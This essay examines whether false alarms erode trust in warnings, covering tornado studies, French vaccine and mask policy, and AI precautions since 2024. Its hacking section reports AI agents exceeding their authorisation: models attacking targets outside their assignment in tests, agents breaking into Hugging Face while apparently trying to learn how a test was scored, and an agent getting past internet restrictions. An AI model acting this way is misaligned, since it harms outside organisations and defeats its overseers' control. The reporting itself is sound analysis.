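People who think a past precaution was a waste may respond less to the next warning. This is called the *cry-wolf effect*, after Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy whose neighbours stopped coming after his false alarms. Experts worry about it a good deal, but the evidence for it is weaker than the fable suggests. Much of that evidence comes from weather forecasting, where warnings are frequent and people soon learn whether the danger arrived.

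### From electric shocks to tornado warnings

The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz ran the classic experiments on false alarms and described them in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He warned volunteers that they would soon receive a painful electric shock, cancelled it, and later gave a similar warning. Signs of fear, such as a faster heartbeat, were weaker the second time. This shows that a cancelled threat makes people less afraid, but not that it makes them less likely to act, since someone can feel calm about a fire alarm and still leave the building.

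Tornado warnings are a better test because people are supposed to act on them, usually by taking shelter at once. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that about 74% of American tornado warnings over a five-year period were false alarms. The US National Weather Service counts a warning as a false alarm if no tornado occurs in the warned area during the warning period, even if the forecaster had good evidence for issuing it. Many of these warnings were reasonable precautions that turned out to be unnecessary.

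People know that sheltering doesn't stop a tornado from forming, so these studies test how they react when a danger did not arise. This makes the studies a better guide to the aftermath of France's unused vaccine than to that of the Y2K repairs.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different *false alarm ratios*, the share of warnings that no tornado follows. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, other things being equal. Deaths are a more objective measure than survey answers, but Simmons and Sutter did not observe how people responded to warnings. Something else that makes tornadoes deadlier in those areas, and that their statistical controls missed, could also explain the result.

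Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues completed 804 telephone interviews, all within about a month of one of 17 storms or warnings. In counties with higher false alarm ratios, people were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. The published coefficients imply that when the ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of taking any action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering, compared with doing nothing, were about 39% lower.

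People seemed unaware of the false alarms that were supposedly affecting them. Nearly 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although most areas had a false alarm ratio above 50%. These ratings did not predict what people did. They may have learned from experience without being able to estimate how often false alarms occurred, or the county's false alarm ratio may have reflected some other factor that influenced their behavior.

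The second explanation is hard to rule out. Everyone interviewed after the same event lived in the same county, so the study in effect compares 17 places. The events ranged from a false alarm in Denver to a Kansas tornado with the second-highest strength rating, and the analysis did not adjust for how severe each storm was. The response rate was only 11%.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (*Cry Wolf Effect?*, 2019) found no sign that false alarms discouraged people from taking action. In 2016 they ran four online surveys of 4,162 people in 12 southeastern states. False alarms made up about 87% of warnings in the average respondent's county, but respondents guessed 39%. Their guesses were unrelated to the actual ratios, which also did not predict whether people had taken action.

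A rough calculation from Lim's published results suggests that a false alarm ratio 10 percentage points higher changed the odds of acting by between a 6% fall and a 15% rise, a range that excludes Trainor's 18% fall. However, Lim's team relied on people's memories of what they had done, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where no tornado had followed any warning in five years.

People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. This may be because people who shelter every time have more reason to notice when nothing happens, not because false alarms encourage sheltering. Respondents also reported relief and gratitude after a false alarm, and no more anger than they felt during a warning. About 58% said false alarms made them more likely to listen to the next warning, while 38% said they would second-guess it, though people may not do what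 they say in a survey.

The cry-wolf effect for tornadoes is therefore uncertain and probably modest. Trainor and colleagues note that most earlier research, including work on hurricanes and floods, had found no such effect. Many Americans still take shelter even when most of the warnings they receive are false alarms.

### Whether to warn less often

If false alarms do make people less responsive, a forecaster can follow the *cost-loss rule* perfectly and still give warnings that few people obey. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, applied the rule to Aesop's village, assuming that six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they run to help, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. Responding costs $60 and prevents a loss of $600, so under the rule the boy should call whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Up to 90%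 of his alarms could be false even if he follows the rule correctly.

Roulston and Smith then assumed that people respond less when false alarms are more common. In the simplest version of their model, the boy is equally likely to face any chance of a wolf from zero to 100%. The average cost, as a fraction of the $600 loss, is

J = 1/2 + q × c × (1 − t) − q × (1 − t²)/2

Here q is the share of calls that the villagers answer, c is the cost-loss ratio of 0.1, and t is the chance of a wolf at which the boy starts calling. The first term is the average loss if nobody responds. The second adds the cost of responding, and the third subtracts the losses that responding prevents.

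Roulston and Smith set q equal to t, so villagers answer 10% of calls if the boy calls at a 10% chance of a wolf and 60% if he waits for a 60% chance. Putting the village's figures into the equation gives these results.

| When the boy calls | Calls that are false alarms | Calls the villagers answer | Average cost each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | None | $300 |
| At a 10% chance | 45% | All | $57 |
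| At a 10% chance | 45% | 10% | $276 |
| At a 59% chance | 21% | 59% | $199 |

The boy should warn these villagers only when a wolf is more likely than not. That recovers only about a third of the losses caused by their distrust, because he no longer warns them about many real wolves. The UK Met Office used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather. The ordinary cost-loss rule would give a much lower threshold, but the higher one might be justified because people don't always obey warnings.

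The model's weak point is that it assumes how false alarms affect obedience to warnings, and Roulston and Smith say this effect is poorly understood. Waiting for more certainty before warning also helps much less with rare disasters. In a more general version of the model, it saves less than 5% when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms. Such people respond only to near-certain warnings, which forecasters can rarely give. A health ministry that waited until a severe pandemic was nearly certain would probably buy vaccine too late.

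Roulston and Smith preferred to publish the probability and let people decide for themselves. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) compared this approach with reducing false alarms. In their experiment, 354 students managed a town's roads for 60 winter nights. Each night they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. A computer advised some of them to salt at a 10% chance of frost, and others at 20%, 30% or 40%.

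The 20% threshold was correct by the cost-loss rule, yet 64% of its recommendations to salt were false alarms. Students who received advice at the 10% threshold trusted the forecasts least, rating them 2.3 out of 6 on average, compared with 2.6 to 2.8 in the other groups. Very high and very low false alarm rates both led to worse decisions. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference, while adding the probability of frost improved the students' decisions and their willingness to follow the advice. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reported that LeClerc and Joslyn described the cry-wolf effect they found as moderate.

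The Weather Service has tried to reduce false alarms. Lim and colleagues note that it has issued fewer of them since 2012, but it has also detected fewer tornadoes and given people less time to take cover. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Simmons saw merit in reducing false alarms. His own 2009 study offers limited support for accepting shorter warnings in exchange, because it found that false alarms and warning time affected casualties about equally, so trading one for the other should not save lives.

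### French vaccination after 2009

The loss of credibility looks much larger in France after the H1N1 pandemic. In national health surveys, the share of adults who favoured vaccination in general fell from about 90% in 2005 to about 61% in 2010, a change that Patrick Peretti-Watel and colleagues analysed in *Eurosurveillance* in 2013.

The quiet outcome cannot explain all of this decline, because interviews for the 2010 survey began in October 2009, when the epidemic was still growing. People who stayed away from the vaccination centres that autumn could not yet know how mild the pandemic would be. Many had heard that the illness was usually mild and distrusted a vaccine that companies had produced so quickly. Some of the distrust therefore came before the waste and helped to cause it.

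Some of that distrust predated the pandemic. In 1998 the French government suspended hepatitis B vaccination in schools after claims that the vaccine caused multiple sclerosis, which most later studies did not support. The narcolepsy reports followed the pandemic, and then in late 2010 the public learned that regulators had left a dangerous diabetes drug, Mediator, on sale for decades. These events could have kept trust low even if France had used every dose of its H1N1 vaccine.

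Support for vaccination in France recovered to about 79% in 2014, slipped to 75% in 2016 and reached roughly 84% in 2019. In a 2016 study of 67 countries, Heidi Larson and colleagues found that 41% of French respondents disagreed that vaccines were safe, compared with an average of 13%.

Flu vaccination rates are better evidence of a lasting effect, because they reflect what people did about a similar disease. In the winter of 2009–10, about 60% of French people whom the health service considered at high risk had the seasonal flu vaccine. The figure fell to about 52% the next winter and about 46% by 2016–17. The sudden first drop is consistent with a reaction to the H1N1 campaign, but the slow decline afterwards could have had many causes.

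Britain also bought far more H1N1 vaccine than it used, yet the share of English children who had received the MMR vaccine by their second birthday rose from about 85% in 2008–09 to about 93% in 2013–14. The comparison is imperfect because MMR uptake was recovering from the earlier autism scare, but it suggests that an unneeded stock of vaccine does not by itself turn a country against vaccination.

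Even in France, the damage did not prevent mass vaccination against COVID-19. By early 2022, about nine in ten adults had been vaccinated. Many probably got vaccinated because the government had required a health pass for cafés and long-distance trains since the previous summer, rather than because their trust had returned.

### The French mask stock

France had far fewer face masks when COVID-19 arrived than it had a decade earlier. At the end of the H1N1 pandemic, the state held about a billion surgical masks and several hundred million of the tighter-fitting FFP2 masks that protect hospital staff. By March 2020 it had fewer than 150 million surgical masks and no FFP2 masks. Many commentators blamed the ridicule that Roselyne Bachelot, the health minister in 2009, had suffered for buying too much.

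The state's stocks of FFP2 and surgical masks shrank for different reasons. In 2013 the government made employers, including hospitals, responsible for protecting their own staff, and it stopped replacing the state's FFP2 masks as they expired. A French Senate inquiry reported in December 2020 that the state still held about 750 million surgical masks at the end of 2017 but only about 100 million two years later. Tests in 2018 had shown that most of the old surgical masks no longer met the required standard, and the health ministry ordered replacements for only a small fraction of them.

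The 2009 pandemic plausibly influenced these decisions. French officials after 2010 had seen a minister blamed for doing too much, whereas the officials in charge of Y2K had expected blame only for doing too little. An official who wanted to save money on masks could also expect little opposition. But this evidence is circumstantial. Most of the surgical masks were kept for eight years after the pandemic, and the stock collapsed under a different government after a laboratory test.

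The United States distributed about 85 million N95 masks, the American equivalent of FFP2, from its national stockpile in 2009 and did not properly replace them before COVID-19, even though it had no scandal on the scale of the French one. Stocks can run down simply because masks expire, replacements cost money and other needs seem more urgent. The memory of 2009 probably made it easier for France to let its mask stockpile shrink, but France might well have run short anyway.

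### Why voters reward relief more than preparation

Voters seldom reward preparation, which gives politicians a more general reason to neglect precautions. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but not where it had spent more on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 of preparedness spending prevented about $15 of later damage.

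If voters reward only relief, a president gains more from spending $1m on a flooded county than from spending the same amount beforehand to prevent $15m of damage. The estimate of $15 saved per dollar is probably too precise to rely on. It comes from a statistical comparison of spending and later damage. In 2005 the Multihazard Mitigation Council, an American expert body, estimated that each dollar of federal mitigation grants saved about $4. By either estimate, preparation saves several times what it costs.

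The study found that voters do not reward preparation, not that they punish it. Many of them may never have heard of the spending. The result therefore supports the idea that preparation goes unnoticed more strongly than the idea that people turn against it when no disaster follows.

Healy and Malhotra call such voters short-sighted, but Sean Gailmard and John Patty offer another explanation in *Preventing Prevention* (2019). In their model, politicians know more than voters about whether a precaution is needed, and some have selfish reasons to spend money on it. A voter who sees the spending cannot tell a necessary precaution from a favour to a contractor, so giving politicians little credit for it can be rational.

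A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose 80 out of 100 mayors are honest and build flood defences only when their engineers say they are needed, which is one time in five. The other 20 are corrupt and always build, because construction firms pay for their campaigns. On average, 16 honest mayors and 20 corrupt ones will build, so voters who know only that their mayor is building should raise their estimate of the chance that she is corrupt from 20% to 56%.

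Voters are less suspicious of spending on relief than of spending on defences, because everyone can see the flood. An honest mayor who wants to be re-elected may therefore leave a necessary defence unbuilt and spend generously on relief later. To solve this problem, voters would need a way to check whether the defence was necessary. Telling them to think further ahead would not solve it, because they are already reasoning correctly from what they know.

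Healy and Malhotra's results fit both explanations, but if Gailmard and Patty are right, voters should reward precautions more when they can see the danger. Research from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic is consistent with this. Damien Bol and colleagues surveyed people in 15 western European countries and compared those who answered just before their country's 2020 lockdown with those who answered just after it began. The second group was more likely to support the governing party and to trust the government.

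This is a counterexample to the claim that voters never reward prevention, since lockdowns were among the most expensive precautions governments had ever taken. But people may also have been rallying behind their leaders in a crisis, as they often do in wartime. The survey measured opinion while the danger was growing, so it cannot show what voters thought after the danger had passed.

### When a warning loses credibility

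Repeated alarms should damage a warner's reputation more than a single one, at least when the precautions could not have prevented the harm. In the road-salting experiment, the students who received the most false alarms trusted the forecasts least. But most of the evidence comes from alarms that repeat within minutes or months. Pandemic warnings may be ten years apart, long enough for people to forget the first one or change their minds about it.

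The burden of taking precautions probably matters too, but tornado studies reveal little about it because sheltering takes so little time. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, or less than an hour per person each year. A needless hurricane evacuation can take days and cost hundreds of dollars, yet Dow and Cutter (1998), whom Trainor and colleagues cite, found that false alarms had little influence on whether people evacuated again.

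It may help if people know why a warning was not followed by harm. When Trainor's team asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that did not happen, but 35% described a warning that nobody should have issued, and a few spoke of lies. The Weather Service had no regular way of telling the public that a warning had been a false alarm or why, so people had to guess. However, how they defined a false alarm did not predict whether they took shelter. Explaining the reasoning behind a warning may not be enough either. In an earlier road-salting experiment, students made no better decisions when the advice explained why following it would benefit them in the long run. Giving them the probability for each night helped more, perhaps because it let them judge that night's risk for themselves.

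Distrust of the source can make these effects worse. People who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer, regardless of the actual false alarm ratio in their county. Trust may have shaped that perception, or false alarms may have reduced trust. In France, many people clearly distrusted vaccines before the doses went unused, and the surplus then seemed to confirm their beliefs.

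## AI precautions since 2024 and how the feared harms turned out

In 2019 OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news. By 2024 many people feared that AI would swing elections. AI companies have since also restricted their models because a model might help somebody make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. The fears about the 2024 elections mostly did not come true. It is too early to judge most of the biological precautions, and some of the hacking that people feared has already happened.

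### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

A *deepfake* is an AI-generated image, recording or video that makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not. Two suspected deepfakes caused alarm before most of 2024's elections, and OPB's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024) mentions both. In Slovakia in September 2023, a recording seemed to catch a leading candidate claiming to rig the vote. In January 2024, an automated phone call that sounded like President Biden told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary.

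Some predictions went much further than these cases. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, called deepfakes of politicians "an atomic bomb" that could change how people vote, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* reports that six weeks before the US presidential election, more than half of Americans were extremely or very concerned that people would use AI to spread misleading information. It argues that the alarm rested on very little evidence.

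The main precaution was a voluntary agreement. On 16 February 2024, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and 15 other companies promised "reasonable precautions" against election deepfakes (PBS, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, 2024). *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024) commits them to eight steps, such as working on ways to label AI-generated content and looking for deepfakes on their platforms. The commitments ran only to the end of 2024, and many begin with words like "seeking to" or "working toward". The accord covers images, audio and video but not written text, which was OpenAI's concern about GPT-2.

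Keeping these promises had a small drawback, since it probably blocked some harmless requests, such as those for jokes or cartoons. In *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, Meta's head of global affairs, Clegg (2024), reported that the company's image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of five leading politicians in the month before the US election. Governing, a magazine about American state and local government, counted 20 states with laws against deceptive AI election content, 15 of which had passed them in 2024, but found no documented case of anyone enforcing them that year.

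The feared wave of deception did not occur. Clegg wrote that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on Meta's platforms during the major elections. That figure calls for some caution because it compares AI content on those topics with misinformation on every topic, and it leaves out any deepfake good enough to escape notice. It also counts items rather than views, so a deepfake that ten million people saw would count the same as one that ten people saw.

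Researchers outside the companies reached similar conclusions. The Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results. Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) reviewed the evidence from 2024 and concluded that traditional sources of influence had mattered far more than AI.

The most detailed look at individual cases is *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections and found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. For example, a California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned version of it to speak to voters, and journalists in Venezuela used AI-generated presenters so that the government could not punish them for their reporting.

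For each of the other 39 cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a voice actor or a video editor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. In the United States, "cheap fakes" made with ordinary editing were seven times as common as AI-generated ones.

Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence gives reason to doubt that the companies averted much harm. Clegg said that Meta's existing policies had been enough to reduce the risk, which credits the precautions with the quiet outcome. But anyone Meta's image generator refused could have used another program or paid an editor. If those substitutes were cheap and few people used them, the refusals probably did not prevent much deception.

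The argument is weaker for mass production, which was part of what people feared, because 10,000 fakes at a few hundred dollars each would be expensive. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that getting false content in front of voters has always been harder than making it, and that the voters most likely to believe it usually agree with it already. They had predicted before 2024 that AI would not cause a flood of political misinformation. That forecast held up, but it also gave them a stake in the conclusion. They acknowledge that the database may be missing many cases, although a similar list from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, had only 133 entries.

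The accord made it harder to find out how much the companies had achieved, because it provided for no audits and no common way of measuring progress. For *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center, a policy institute, asked all 27 companies that had signed by then what they had done. Twelve replied, and the researchers had to rely on the companies' own accounts.

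The warnings about 2024 contained two claims. The more modest one was that some people would use deepfakes to deceive voters. The Slovak recording and the New Hampshire calls were decent evidence for it, and a voluntary agreement that demanded little was a sensible precaution, though most of it turned out to be unneeded. The claim that deepfakes could transform election results that year had much less evidence and was closer to a false alarm. Because it was specifically about 2024, nobody can defend it as merely early.

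### Elections since 2024

A broader forecast that deepfakes will eventually disrupt elections can still be defended that way. The Brennan Center wrote in February 2025 that the tactics seen in 2024 were very likely "just the beginning". Linzer and Harper (2025) warned in *Countdown to the Midterms* that the lack of catastrophe "should not be mistaken for stability". Both could be right, but neither statement sets a date by which a lack of disruption would count against it, so the elections held since then are the best available check.

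Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, ran a detector on images from 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit from the days around Canada's vote on 28 April 2025 and flagged 5.9% of the images as AI-generated. In tests, the detector had caught about 78% of fake images and wrongly flagged 0.8% of real ones. If it was equally accurate on these images, about 6.6% of them were fake, and roughly one in eight flagged images was real.

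Politically harmful images accounted for only 0.1% of views on X, and about half of the flagged images were harmless or had nothing to do with politics. Realistic pictures made to look like news photographs were fairly rare, but they attracted more views than most other kinds of political deepfake. The study did not cover audio, which both of the alarming early cases had used, and it measured how many people saw an image rather than how many believed it.

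The American midterm elections of November 2026 involved far more AI. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that campaigns and their supporters spent at least $187m on advertisements made with AI, more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 election cycle. That would make the 2024 total about $60,000, so part of the increase may come from better counting. The estimate comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, and even the new total is too low because many advertisers do not disclose that they used AI. By early September, the group had identified 164 such advertisements, 69% of which had no disclaimer (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026).

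Strategists from both parties thought the advertisements had made little difference. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that over 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Those losses are weak evidence that the advertisements didn't work, because a candidate who lost by five points might have lost by seven without them. Many of the advertisements were also obvious fantasies, such as one that showed a Democratic Senate candidate and his allies hiding inside a Trojan horse. Hardly anyone will mistake that for real footage, so we can infer little from its failure about what a convincing fake could do.

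In the last days of the campaign, videos that appeared to be Russian and at least partly AI-generated made false accusations against two Democratic Senate candidates (Swenson, 2026, *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people*). X removed the first posts, but copies stayed online, some with hundreds of shares. One of the two, James Talarico, still won his race in Texas. In October, OpenAI said it had stopped an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. That operation was much closer to the misuse OpenAI had described in 2019 than anything it saw while releasing GPT-2.

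It is hard to credit the safeguards for the lack of visible damage in 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports Brennan Center tests in which chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories. But most of them could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own, and some still produced fake election pictures.

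State laws do not seem to have done much to discourage candidates from using AI either. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) examined material from 12,977 American candidates from 2023 to 2025 for AI-generated text and images. Use of such content rose significantly, and campaigns often did not disclose it. Candidates in states with laws on AI-generated campaign content used modestly less of it in federal races, but not in state and local races. Most of these laws cover only deceptive content, whereas the study counted all AI-generated content, so it cannot show whether the laws reduced deception.

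The elections of 2025 and 2026 had weak safeguards and much more AI content, but that content had no measured effect on any result. This makes it less likely that precautions prevented the feared harms in 2024. AI fakes could still cause problems later because they are getting better. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist in Texas, told KPBS that by 2028 nobody will be able to tell an AI-generated advertisement from an ordinary one.

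### Biological safeguards and the trial with novices

Warnings about an election can be checked on a known date, but a biological attack could come in any year or never. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with precautions it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which are meant for models that could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it took these precautions without having established that Opus 4 was that dangerous, because it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models.

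OpenAI did much the same two months later, when it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks by itself, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its own safety rules. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Anthropic tightened security to prevent theft of the model and added classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous questions and answers. The classifiers use computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by Anthropic's researchers, reports that a prototype increased the computing power needed to run a model by about 24% and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. A biologist with a harmless question is more likely to be refused than the average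 user.

Under the cost-loss rule, even an expensive safeguard of this kind could be worthwhile. Suppose it costs $100m a year and an attack would do $100bn of damage. The safeguard then pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of an attack by 0.1 percentage points. But nobody could detect such a small reduction by waiting to see whether attacks happen.

No biological attack had been publicly linked to either product by October 2026, but this is almost no evidence about whether the models gave dangerous help. Suppose an observer thought there was a 30% chance that they did, and a 2% chance that such help would lead to an attack within 18 months. After 18 months without an attack, she should lower her estimate only from 30% to 29.6%, even if she thinks the safeguards are useless.

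Experiments are more informative than the absence of attacks. In a small trial that Anthropic described when it released Opus 4, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. But carrying out even a good plan requires practical laboratory skill.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the laboratory work itself. Previous hands-on studies had been brief or had involved at most ten people. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with access to AI models or with only the internet, on tasks that together resembled the work needed to produce a virus. They registered their plan in advance, and independent judges decided who had succeeded.

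Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core series of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. On this evidence, mid-2025 models did not turn novices into capable virologists.

With only nine successes, however, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. By a rough calculation, the success rate with AI models could be anywhere from about a fifth of the internet group's rate to almost three times that rate. The results for individual tasks also suggest a possible benefit. The group with AI models did better on four of the five tasks, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells in a dish, compared with 55% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, although their plausible range included no benefit.

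Because the trial's participants were novices, it also leaves open how much a model helps an expert. Most of the novices failed whether or not they had a model, perhaps because they lacked skills that come only with practice. A trained virologist already has those skills, so if she is stuck on one difficult step, a good suggestion might be all she needs. But she might also gain less than a novice would, because she already knows most of what she could learn from the model.

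The trial also cannot show what newer models do, because its participants worked in the summer of 2025 and the companies had released better models by the time the results came out in February 2026. As of October 2026, nobody had published a similar laboratory trial with a model from that year.

Anthropic's assessment has become more worrying since then. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), the company judged that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it had not reached the company's next threshold, which concerns help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic was judging its own product, though it has little obvious reason to exaggerate the product's dangers when customers and regulators will read the assessment. Well-resourced actors, who presumably also have some expertise, are very different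 from the novices in the trial.

The safeguards on the 2025 models were probably an unneeded precaution against novices. They were not a false alarm, because both companies said openly that they were unsure, and the evidence at the time justified their uncertainty. It is still unclear whether the 2026 models need safeguards against well-resourced groups. If those safeguards stop an attack, the public may never hear about it.

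### Restricted hacking models and the break-in at Hugging Face

Companies had firmer evidence for their warnings about hacking, because people had already used AI for it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. A model that is good at finding weaknesses in software helps both attackers and defenders, and companies feared that attackers would exploit those weaknesses before defenders could fix them.

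In April 2026 Anthropic therefore gave only a limited group of users access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Outside tests suggested that the general concern was reasonable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported the following month in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that models were improving on its hacking tasks faster than the earlier trend.

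OpenAI went from a precautionary capability rating to a firm one in about seven months. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in hacking capability because it could not rule that level out. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the top level in its rules. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

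The Institute had also tested Astra before its release, with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off. In a simulation, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Like the Y2K clock tests, these runs reveal a fault but can't show how much damage it would do outside the simulation.

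Later in September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

The companies have not said how much these restrictions cost them, but they gave up sales, and OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer. Others lose out too, such as small software firms that cannot use the strongest model to find weaknesses in their own products.

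One of the feared harms became visible in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. An *agent* is an AI program that carries out a series of actions by itself. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It thought these agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored.

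Anthropic, too, disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. In September OpenAI reported that another agent had got past restrictions on its internet access during training, and the company stopped the training run.

These break-ins make it very hard to claim that companies invented the hacking danger for publicity. As with a warner's reputation, a harm that gets through the precautions is far stronger evidence about the danger than a year without harm. But the break-ins do not show that limiting the release of Mythos Preview or Astra was right. A limited release keeps a model away from outsiders who might misuse it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of OpenAI's own test, whose isolation failed, so restricting customers' access could not have stopped them.

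The danger from outsiders is still unresolved. By October 2026, Mythos Preview had been in limited use for about six months and Astra for about one. Other developers may provide some evidence if they release equally capable models with fewer restrictions. The restrictions on Mythos Preview and Astra will look like unneeded precautions if those models cause few attacks, and well judged if attacks multiply.

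Outsiders may never be able to check the fears about GPT-6.1 Astra against a released model, as they could once OpenAI published GPT-2. They can't observe a cancelled model, so its critics and defenders will have to argue from the internal tests.

### Where each case stood in late 2026

| Feared harm | Precaution | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes would be used to deceive some voters in 2024 | Munich accord, refused image requests, state laws | A few dozen known cases, most of them cheap to copy without AI | Sensible insurance, mostly unneeded |
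| Deepfakes would transform the results in 2024 | The same | No measured effect on any result | Closer to a false alarm |
| Deepfakes will disrupt later elections | State laws and companies' own rules | Much more AI content and some foreign fakes, but no measured effect on a result | **Unresolved** |
| Novices would make biological weapons with the models of 2025 | ASL-3 and "High" safeguards | No known attack, and no clear benefit to novices in the laboratory trial | Probably unneeded insurance |
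| Well-resourced groups will make biological weapons with newer models | Continued safeguards | No known attack and no published laboratory trial | **Unresolved** |
| Outsiders will use the strongest models for hacking | Limited access to Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra | Too little time has passed | **Unresolved** |
| AI agents would break into real systems by themselves | Isolated tests | Agents broke into Hugging Face and other organisations | The harm occurred and the precaution failed |
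| GPT-6.1 Astra would exceed its authority in public use | Cancelled release | The public never used it | **Unresolved**, perhaps permanently |

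## Whether charges of overreaction have weakened support for AI safeguards

Critics often accuse people who warn about AI of crying wolf. Past false alarms may plausibly have eroded support for AI safeguards, but so far people have asserted this without showing it. American polls show high and fairly steady concern about AI. Safeguards have suffered political defeats, but competition with China and commercial interests explain those at least as well as the accusation does.

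### Warnings that did not come true

In a post on 21 September 2026, reprinted in Townhall's *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (2026), President Trump wrote that the people who once said global warming would kill everyone within twelve years were now saying the same about AI. He called the AI warnings an even bigger hoax than climate change. He is wrong to call climate change a hoax, since the climate has warmed, and he gave no evidence in the post that the same people made both predictions.

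The political scientist John Mueller makes the argument more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026). He cites a British prime minister who said after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, who wrote in 1979 that the world was heading for a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds a 1964 article announcing an age of famine, and calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong.

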